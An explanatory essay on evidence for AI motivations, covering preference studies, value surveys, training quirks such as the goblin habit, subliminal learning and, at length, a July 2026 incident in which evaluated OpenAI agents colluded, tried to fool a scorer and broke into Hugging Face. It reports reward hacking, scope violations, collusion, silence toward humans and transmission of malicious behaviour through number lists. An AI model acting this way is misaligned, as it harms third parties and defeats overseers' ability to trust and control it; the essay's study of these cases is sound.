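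The original result is harder to dismiss because the choices involved different numbers of lives. A model that used nationality only to break ties would save more people whenever the numbers differed, so it should not produce an exchange rate of ten to one. But Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the rate would remain if the model could give a neutral answer. A useful test would offer that option while varying the numbers. If GPT-4o then chose nine Americans over one Japanese person, the exchange rate would have been a product of the method.

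### How much the wording matters

Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the presentation, reversing the order of the answers in one comparison and asking for an answer's number instead of its text in another. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

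In a less direct test, the models judged pairs of job application letters. Each pair was one letter that GPT-4o had rewritten in two ways, for example to sound individualistic or collectivist. Which version a model favoured could depend heavily on whether it had to explain its reasoning first. For letters that stressed long-term or short-term thinking, requiring an explanation first changed the average rating by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

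Mazeika and colleagues found much more stable preferences. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". GPT-4o's ranking of the outcomes hardly changed. It also stayed much the same when the question came after a long programming task.

Both results could be right because the two groups measured different things. A ranking that runs from a free apartment in New York to an asteroid impact contains many large differences, which can keep the overall correlation high even if close comparisons change. Opinion questions and pairs of competent application letters involve much smaller differences. Forced choices seem fairly reliable for identifying what a model ranks near the top and bottom, but narrow preferences that rest on a single wording call for caution. Comparing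 the lives of people from two countries is probably a close comparison, at least when the numbers are equal.

### People and models on one scale

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared language models with people by giving both the same questions. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. They took answers from about 95,000 respondents from 2017 to 2022 and put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models.

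They converted all the answers into scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each person or model is then a point in ten-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how different their scores are. The table gives some distances from the average of all human respondents.

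| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B (Tencent) | 0.410 |
| Doubao 1.5 (ByteDance) | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.608 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1.505 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.527 between humans. The models they class as closed-source were typically 0.984 from the human average, and those they class as open-source were typically 0.752 from it. Only two models in their detailed list, both versions of Hunyuan, had distances below 0.527.

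The models also stand apart from whole countries. To compare groups, the researchers used a measure that combines the difference between their average scores with the difference in how their members vary:

*W*² = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + *S*,

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the two averages and *S* is zero if both groups vary in the same way. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than this even from the country they resembled most, and about 92% of the squared gap came from the averages. About half of a representative set of models also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

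The models are less clearly outside the range of individual people. Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five types. The rarest, about one person in ten, scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and most leading models resembled this type. Its centre was 0.691 from the human average, further than Claude Opus 4.6. So GPT-5's answers are unlike those of any country's population, but they have something in common with those of adventurous, independent people.

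Zhang and colleagues suspect that training amplifies the values that people describe most positively. If they are right, much of the distance between models' answers and people's comes from models giving an idealised version of human answers. Models would then differ from most people without having a non-human aim. The difference would also have come from human text and ratings, so it fails the test of independence from human data.

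One paper argues that a stable core of values lies beneath the models' changeable answers, but its first piece of evidence is weak. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to guess which emoji belonged with a tweet, and they often repeated the same wrong guess, which shows a persistent error rather than a value. The paper's later experiments, which placed the models in imaginary situations with economic hardship, social pressure or danger, are more relevant. The models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism shifted easily, while those for universalism and benevolence barely moved.

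It is also hard to make a model answer like a particular group of people. Khan and colleagues told models to respond as someone from a given country would. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. They were still almost twice as far when the researchers optimised the prompts using real human answers.

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, asked 75 models and 376 people how important six qualities are for an AI to function well. The qualities were performance, adaptability, social good, ethics, good relations with users, and agency, meaning the ability to set and pursue goals independently. Most models put them in the same order as people did, though some exaggerated the differences between them. Larger and newer models were not consistently closer to people.

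Both models and people gave agency a low priority. In an earlier round, 11 models ranked the six qualities 20 times each, and agency came last all 220 times. These rankings don't show that language models have little desire for independence, because the models, like the people, were describing what makes an AI good. A model's answers could reflect people's distrust of independent machines even if the model doesn't share it. Lau and colleagues also treat the answers as statements about ideal AI, not as evidence of internal states.

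Autenrieth's study of education suggests that a model is most likely to differ from people on questions that divide them. GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the 23 experts who had rated his teaching principles when the experts agreed with each other. It also took clear positions where they were divided, such as favouring emotional responsiveness. Only one of the 17 experts in the final round wanted an AI to provide emotional support itself instead of recognising stress and referring the pupil to a person, while eight thought there was a place for both.

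These models provide fewer independent observations than there are models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different companies' models became more alike as the models improved, and they suspect overlapping training text is the cause. Once preferences are highly correlated, testing more models adds little evidence, just as testing more people adds little when they all share one biological design. If 106 models share a dislike of coercion, they may all have acquired it from the same books and websites.

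### Values that are not on the questionnaire

A questionnaire written for humans can only measure values that its authors thought of. If the pebble-sorters took the World Values Survey, they would probably score high on tradition and conformity, since they punish anyone who builds an incorrect heap. The results would place them somewhere among human societies but wouldn't show that they care about prime numbers. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's large distance from the average person can only mean that it differs in how strongly it holds ten human values.

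In *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), Pablo Biedma and colleagues tried to derive categories of values from the models instead. They collected the words that more than 30 language models used for values and looked for words that belonged together. Psychologists have studied human personality this way, on the theory that people invent words for the differences that matter to them. Biedma and colleagues found three broad dimensions, which they called competence, character and integrity, and concluded that the models have a structured but non-human system of values.

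The three dimensions differ from Schwartz's and leave out much of what matters to a creature with a body, such as pleasure and physical security. But they are still familiar, because they are qualities people want in someone who works for them, such as an accountant, and companies train language models to do such work.

Lau and colleagues found something similar when they derived their six qualities from the models' own answers. They asked 11 models open questions about what it means for an AI to function well and counted 547 mentions of different themes in the replies. Ethics and performance made up about 71% of the mentions. Agency made up less than 2% and appeared almost only when the question was about autonomous or flourishing AI. The researchers had not supplied a list of values, but the question still suggested what kind of answer would fit.

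A deeper limitation of asking a model to name its values is that it might be unable to report a preference that no human has. The theory about words works for people because they made their languages to suit their own concerns. A language model learned this human vocabulary, so if training had given it such a preference, it might have no word for it.

Asking a model to choose between outcomes avoids part of this problem, because the model can act on a value without naming it. However, people wrote the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* too, and they chose events that seemed important to them. These studies would probably have missed, for example, the goblin habit that some language models picked up in training. Finding strange preferences would require comparing many outcomes that differ in ways no one expects to matter, and looking for choices that a model's known values don't explain.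 Langosco and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they let their agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

### From answers to actions

A rat shows what it wants by pressing a lever, whereas most of these experiments only record which letter a model writes. To check whether the preferences influence more than these multiple-choice answers, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum in Boston if they could save only one. They had separately measured how each model ranked the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so 36.6% of the time.

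Since the museum has many paintings, 60% is far more than chance. The preferences therefore predict what a model writes when nobody gives it a list, as well as which of two letters it chooses. But the model gives up nothing by naming a painting, and a good knowledge of art would lead it to name the same masterpiece in both tests. The experiment shows that the two kinds of answer agree, but it doesn't show that a model would work to bring about the outcome.

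The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's value from the numbers inside a model as it processed the description. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes did little better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, roughly 70 times as large, they predicted choices almost as well as the values fitted directly to the model's answers. The ranking is therefore present in the larger model before it picks a letter.

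However, a network can contain information that it does not use. To test whether the model uses this value, researchers would have to alter it inside the model, as with the maze network, and check whether both the model's answers and its work changed. The probes alone cannot show whether the model is ranking what it wants or what people generally consider good.

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by training it further. They had a larger model simulate American citizens of various ages, jobs and political affiliations, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose each option about as often as the simulated citizens did. On new questions, its agreement with the majority of them rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When asked open questions, it named its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training. Its free answers therefore still partly matched its rankings,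 although the match was already rather weak in a model this small.

Other evidence suggests a gap between what models say and what they do. Lau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hua Shen and others in which the values models stated differed from those that informed their actions. The application letters are further evidence, since judging a letter is closer to real work than answering a survey, and the models' preferences there changed with details of the task. A ranking of outcomes is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a model will do as an agent. The gap doesn't show that a model has no values, because people's stated values are also imperfect guides to their behaviour.

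The difference between stating a preference and acting on it matters most when the preference is about the model's own future. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tended to give lower rankings to futures in which a strong preference of theirs would be reversed. Bostrom predicts that a system with a goal will have a reason to protect that goal. But Mazeika and colleagues say their result does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. A model might rank such a future low without doing anything to prevent it.

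Outcome devaluation would be a better test, and part of it is easy to run on a language model. If a model ranks a free apartment highly, an experimenter could tell it that a flood has made the building uninhabitable and see whether the apartment drops in the ranking. It almost certainly would, because any competent reader understands what a flood does. The harder part is to give the model a long task in which it can bring about one of two outcomes, without asking which it prefers. To pass, it would have to work towards the outcome it had ranked higher, find another route when the experimenter blocks the first one, and stop if it learns that the outcome has lost its value. None of the forced-choice experiments tests for this.

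## Tastes that training produced by accident

In the forced-choice experiments, researchers decided in advance which outcomes to ask about. Users noticed some other tastes by chance, and someone found another by connecting two copies of a model and reading what they wrote. No designer planned for a model to talk about goblins or drift into mysticism, so these could be motivations that a system developed by itself. A model can repeat a word constantly without wanting anything, so better evidence of a motivation would be the model making an extra effort to get what it seems to like.

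### Goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, OpenAI's new model, was overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The company was not very worried at the time.

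GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures more often, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers were only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, almost 80 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

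The playful instructions could account for some of this, but OpenAI also found a cause in the training. It compared the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

The model earned this reward only when it had the Nerdy instructions, but it also began mentioning goblins more often without them. The same weights produce the answers for every personality, so reinforcement learning under one set of instructions can also change the answers under another. When OpenAI tracked the words through training, their use increased in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, though from different starting levels.

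The habit could then pass to later models. Developers often save answers that a model wrote during training and use them as examples for a model to imitate in further training. If some of the saved answers mention goblins, the model that imitates them will mention goblins more often, and its answers may become examples in turn. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were relevant.

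OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This fits the explanation that the habit spread through the examples but doesn't prove it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI discovered the faulty reward, so it may also have learned the habit from that reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

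The goblins were mostly figures of speech. One user quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". The model was still dealing with the bugs, and only its names for them were unusual. A model that wanted goblins might steer a conversation about taxes towards folklore, or choose a task because it involved goblins, but OpenAI reports nothing like this.

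OpenAI also tried something close to blocking the route when it told GPT-5.5, in its coding tool Codex, never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI does not mention the model looking for a way around this instruction. A habit would probably stop after such an instruction, but an obedient assistant might also give up something it really preferred.

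The habit may have gone beyond single words. OpenAI's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of keyboard characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. But unicorns are hard to draw that way, and one bad drawing is not much evidence. The simplest description of the goblin case is that training rewarded a verbal habit, which then spread to situations where it earned no reward.

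### The words that rewards favour

The Nerdy reward favoured goblins, though no one at OpenAI intended it to, and other training signals have peculiarities too. Many developers use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers. They train it on many comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, then use its scores in place of human judgements.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested directly what such programs favour. Ten publicly available reward models scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each model had a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

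One small reward model gave its highest score to "LOVE" in capital letters. It also gave a very high score to "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig invented in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another reward model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, while the first model's went to slurs and words for violence. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these group names had appeared disproportionately in answers that human raters rejected as unsafe.

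The researchers compared the reward models with people using data from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. More than 12,000 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between things such as sliced bread and bicycle lanes. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average *τ* between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 77% of pairs.

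The visitors ranked the universe first, but its average rank across the reward models was 320th. The reward models also ranked breathing much lower than the visitors did. Five of the ten models ranked unconditional love first, and one ranked the sports bra first. Some disagreement between the visitors and the models is unsurprising, because the visitors were not a representative sample of humanity and saw pictures that the models did not. Differences between the models are harder to explain this way, since all ten scored the same list.

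The oddest results came from a search for the highest-scoring longer answers. One of the top-scoring answers about the best thing ever ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Each piece resembles something raters might like, but hardly anyone would write the whole thing. A language model that only maximized this score would produce quite strange answers.

Developers usually add a penalty during training that keeps the language model's writing close to how it wrote before. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how the quirks they found interact with this kind of training. A reward model also has no motivation, because it only assigns scores and never acts on them. But training on its scores can give a language model preferences that no rater held and that nobody could have predicted from the raters' guidelines alone.

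### Two copies of Claude

No known reward explains the next case. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing published in May 2025, describes what happened when the company connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom.

The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness and their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached cosmic unity or something similar, and the copies often used Sanskrit words or replaced words with emojis or blank space. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, almost 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

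Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and calls it a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a condition that a system settles into from many different starting points. The drift also occurred in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one test, the model began by planning a secret criminal network and ended with phrases from Zen Buddhism.

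An attractor, a state that a system settles into from many starting points, isn't necessarily a goal. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom without having any goal. If a system does have a goal, the goal should affect what it chooses.

One version of the experiment let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked. They stopped after about seven turns on average. By then they had talked about consciousness and thanked each other, but they were usually still well short of the mystical stage. This is good evidence that they didn't strongly desire that stage. It isn't conclusive, because a copy with no memory of earlier conversations might not know that the stage lies ahead.

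When Anthropic showed the model some of these transcripts, it called the exchanges joyous and said they should continue. Praising such exchanges is different from steering a conversation towards them, and Anthropic warns that it trained the model to be helpful, not to report accurately on its internal states.

Another explanation needs no desire. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer Jake Eaton describes the drift as a kind of feedback loop. Suppose each reply is 10% more effusive than the one before. After *t* turns, effusiveness has grown by a factor of

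1.1^*t*,

which is about 2 after seven turns and about 17 after thirty. The figure of 10% is invented, but it shows how a slight tendency to match and exceed the other speaker's warmth could produce an extreme ending. It also fits the early endings, because the conversations stopped before the growth had gone far. A human partner would normally break the loop by getting bored or asking for something.

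If this is right, models with a weaker tendency to echo enthusiasm should drift less. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives some support. Between the early and late parts of conversations, its measure of admiration rose from 0.059 to 0.213 for Google's Gemini Flash Lite but fell slightly, from 0.037 to 0.029, for xAI's Grok 4.1. Models other than Claude also drift. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all reached the spiritual stage in the first half of their conversations, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which stage each conversation had reached.

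A feedback loop explains the intensity of these conversations better than it explains their subject, since two enthusiastic speakers could just as well end up praising football. Perhaps the model talks about consciousness because it is an obvious topic for two AI systems with nothing else to do, and human writing on the subject often leads to mysticism. An experimenter could test for a motivation by making one speaker keep returning to a dull topic and seeing whether the other tries to steer the conversation back to consciousness.

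Claude Opus 4 does act on some other preferences. In a separate experiment with 850 simulated users, where it could again end conversations, it was most likely to do so when users were abusive or asked for harmful content, and it rarely did so when they wanted help with code. This looks much more like a motivation than the mystical drift does, because the model used an option it had to avoid something. But developers deliberately train models to avoid harm.

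### Owls in lists of numbers

The copies of Claude influenced each other through what they wrote about. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can also influence another through text with no apparent connection to the subject, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat it with several animals.

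The experimenters tell one copy of a model, the "teacher", that it loves a particular animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. They then train a second copy, the "student", to produce the remaining lists, without telling it anything about the animal. When they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is, it sometimes prefers the teacher's animal.

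Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model named the owl 1.1% of the time before training and 30.7% on average afterwards. Results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 16 percentage points.

The lists can carry the preference because the instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. For a list *r*, Liu and colleagues calculate a preference gap,

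log *P*(*r* | owl instruction) − log *P*(*r* | neutral instruction),

where the second term is an average over several neutral instructions. Suppose the teacher has to choose between two numbers and normally picks each half the time, but the owl instruction makes it pick the first 60% of the time. The gap is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for the first number and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for the second, using natural logarithms. Since the teacher writes the first more often, the average is

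0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.02.

The average is never negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's choices at all. A student that starts as an identical copy can therefore predict the lists a little better by changing in the direction the owl instruction would have pushed it. Each list has hardly any effect, but the effects of thousands can add up.

This suggests that the preference should transfer poorly between different models, because they may not associate owls with the same numbers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used three models as teachers and students, and trained each student on the lists that had the largest gaps when measured with that student. The table shows how often the students then preferred owls.

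| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Mismatched associations are only part of the explanation, however. In five of the six pairings of different models, the chosen lists started with a larger average gap than the lists in the corresponding same-model experiment. Some of these students moved towards owls early in training but did not keep going.

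The transfer can fail even between copies of the same model. Nief and colleagues found no transfer for any animal when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while ranks that were too low or too high weakened the effect. A liking for dolphins did not transfer at any rank they tried.

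The effect also depended on an apparently irrelevant line at the start of the conversation. One student learned its lists after a line that said the student was ChatGPT. It later mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when it saw the same line, but in only 0.9% when the line said it was Qwen. A real preference should outlast such a change of wording, and this one did not. The student also only answered questions, so the 97.9% measures only what it said about wolves.

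Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the effect there depends on the same details. Lists of numbers can also transmit malicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues used instructions to make the teacher malicious, and found that the Qwen student gave malicious answers 29.5% of the time, compared with none before training. The Llama student hardly changed. A tendency to give malicious answers could do real damage even if it were only a habit.

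### Familiar things, unfamiliar routes

People have liked, feared or written about goblins, owls and cosmic unity for centuries, so these cases do little to widen the known range of motivations, even if we count them as motivations. These subjects came from human text or, in the case of the owls, from a sentence that a researcher wrote.

The models acquired these tastes in less familiar ways, some stranger than others. The goblin habit has a fairly close human counterpart. A teacher who gets laughs with a catchphrase in class may start using it at home, and her children may pick it up. But people never talk with exact copies of themselves. The owls are the clearest case of an unfamiliar process, because nobody comes to love owls by studying an owl lover's random numbers. The effect depends on the student and teacher models starting with the same weights, and no two people start with identical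 brains.

An unfamiliar process can therefore give a model a taste for something familiar to people. One reason is that a language model learns its concepts from human writing, so an accident in training will often strengthen something people already have a word for. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that such accidents aren't likely to take a model far from human concerns. But people also notice an accident most easily when they have a word for what it strengthened. OpenAI could count goblins because a researcher had seen a few and knew what to look for. If the reward had favoured a certain sentence rhythm, or one of two equally good ways to write a program, users would have had much less to complain about, and the habit might have passed from model to model without anyone measuring it.

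## The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Models didn't have to overcome any obstacle to mention goblins or discuss cosmic unity, so those cases barely tested whether they wanted anything. A much harder test happened by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks communicated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, sometimes for days.

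Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

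The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works. Most were extremely long, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The copies made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it lied to them. OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages from the chains of thought, so many of their examples are paraphrases. Their account of the agents' motives is the most detailed independent one, but its counts are rough.

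### A passing score

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve this way, although none was meant to be.

The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI called this persistence a key driver of their misbehaviour (quoted in Reece, 2026). Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass and found one another in the process. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to get a pass from it. Most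 of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find clues there.

An AI reader labelled the reasons that 100 agents had for joining the attack. All 100 joined in the hour when the most agents did. The table lists most of the reasons, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
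| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. The AI reader also judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or transcripts. These two aims overlap, because another agent's transcript might show how the scorer had treated that agent.

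*Deviant Machines* (November 2026) calls the motive contested. Hugging Face's investigators thought the attacker was looking for solutions to copy, while OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag. If OpenAI is right, the answers alone can't have been the main motive. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) argues that the agents came to the message board because their tasks were infeasible, and that their belief about the scorer explains much of what they did afterwards.

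### A check that did not exist

The scorer did not read transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents, and any of them could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it had worked out. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to pass that check. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI calling this "a failed metagame".

The mistake is strong evidence that the agents were acting on both a belief and a goal. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to pass and thought the correct flag would not be enough. If they had only learned a habit of submitting a correct flag once they had one, they would have submitted it and passed. They would have done the same if they had wanted to pass and known how the scorer worked. If they had believed in the check but not cared about passing, they would have had no reason to do anything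 about it.

They apparently got this belief from something they read, and it changed their behaviour without any further training. The CoinRun agent could not have done this. In this respect the agents were more like a rat that passes the devaluation test.

The agents expected the scorer to look for the first place where the flag appeared in a transcript, and their behaviour also varied with whether they had already seen their flag. Those that had seen it called themselves "poisoned" and tried to find a way to undo the damage. Others avoided seeing theirs, and some warned newcomers not to look. A general urge to break into things would not explain this difference.

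Something close to outcome devaluation happened once, though the evidence is ambiguous. One agent, which coordinated much of the work, hoped that Hugging Face's systems had some connection with the tests. After the agents it sent to look found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

An experimenter could test these motives better by telling some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass should then submit the flag and stop, while agents that enjoyed the investigation, or cared mostly about the group, might keep working. Outsiders can't run this test on the main model, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, but they could run it on others.

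### Risking their own task for the group

Some of the experiments could easily have ruined the task of the agent that ran them. Agents volunteered to run them anyway, and several ended their own runs in the process. One agent set up a test whose result would reach the others only after its own run had finished, and noted that it would never see the result, so it can't have been expecting a favour in return. Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

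They describe this as a general inclination to help "peers". This is compatible with the table, where only 21 of 100 agents joined the attack to help others, because an agent can be willing to help its peers and still have another reason for joining a particular project, as people often do at work.

The sacrifices were also cheaper than they sound. Agents often looked for volunteers among those that had little time left or had already seen their flag, and these had little hope of passing. Suppose an agent has a probability *q* of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of *N* other agents by *d* each. If it values another agent's pass at a fraction *w* of its own, it should volunteer when

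*wNd* > *q*.

If an agent has a 1% chance of passing and its sacrifice would give 300 others one percentage point each, *w* only has to exceed 1/300. If the agent has a 50% chance, *w* has to exceed 1/6. These figures are invented, but some of the agents reasoned similarly. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another had proposed one of the riskier experiments and prepared to run it on itself. It estimated that the risk to its own task might be more than 20%, decided the likely benefit was too small and called the experiment off minutes before submitting. The agents' conduct therefore fits a weak concern for others combined with a much stronger wish to pass.

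Other agents sometimes also applied pressure. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent told the volunteer that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds. The volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness favoured going ahead. It appears to have decided to go ahead, though the researchers could not confirm that it did.

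### Agents that had doubts

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent, however, judged that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and decided not to take part. *Deviant Machines* quotes a second refusal from OpenAI's report: "clearly unethical. We won't".

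In another case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to data. It asked the other agents for consent, and one vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack too. Ethical considerations could therefore change what these agents did, but the wish to pass usually outweighed them.

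None of the agents tried to alert a human. The search for such attempts found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noticed the problem with what they were doing and continued, which sets this case apart from most reported accidents with AI agents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents and ran current models on them. Of the 72 that had caused harm in the real world, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents had done what the task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also serving a live website. Such accidents show little about what an agent wants.

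These agents were not a random sample, however. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If about a third of them had impossible tasks, thousands must have failed without joining the message board. Those that reached it were probably unusually persistent or had more time. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, but they had already been cheating together.

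### Where the motives came from

Some experts deny that the agents had a motive. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, published before the METR report, the AI entrepreneur Daniel Hulme says that models have no intent and that any intent belongs to the people who train them. Another expert in the article compares the agents to a dog that leaves through an open gate because the nearest ball is in the park. But a dog that goes to the park for a ball wants the ball, even if its owner taught it to fetch. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that the agents had a secret agenda, but little reason to doubt that they had motivations. The agents were also less literal than the dog, since they already had the flag and thought it wouldn't be good enough.

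Training for high scores probably explains much of the agents' motivation. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the July test was scored. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or the scorer caught it cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an October 2026 Fortune report.

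An agent that cannot solve its task and has a probability *p* of cheating successfully then expects a score of *p* from cheating and zero from honesty, if a pass is worth 1. With an extra penalty *c* for getting caught, the expected score from cheating becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive only if *c* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). If cheating works one time in ten, a penalty of just over a ninth of a pass is enough to make honesty the better choice. The July runs were tests rather than training, so their scoring can't have taught the agents to cheat. But agents that had learned to maximise their scores would have had nothing to lose by trying.

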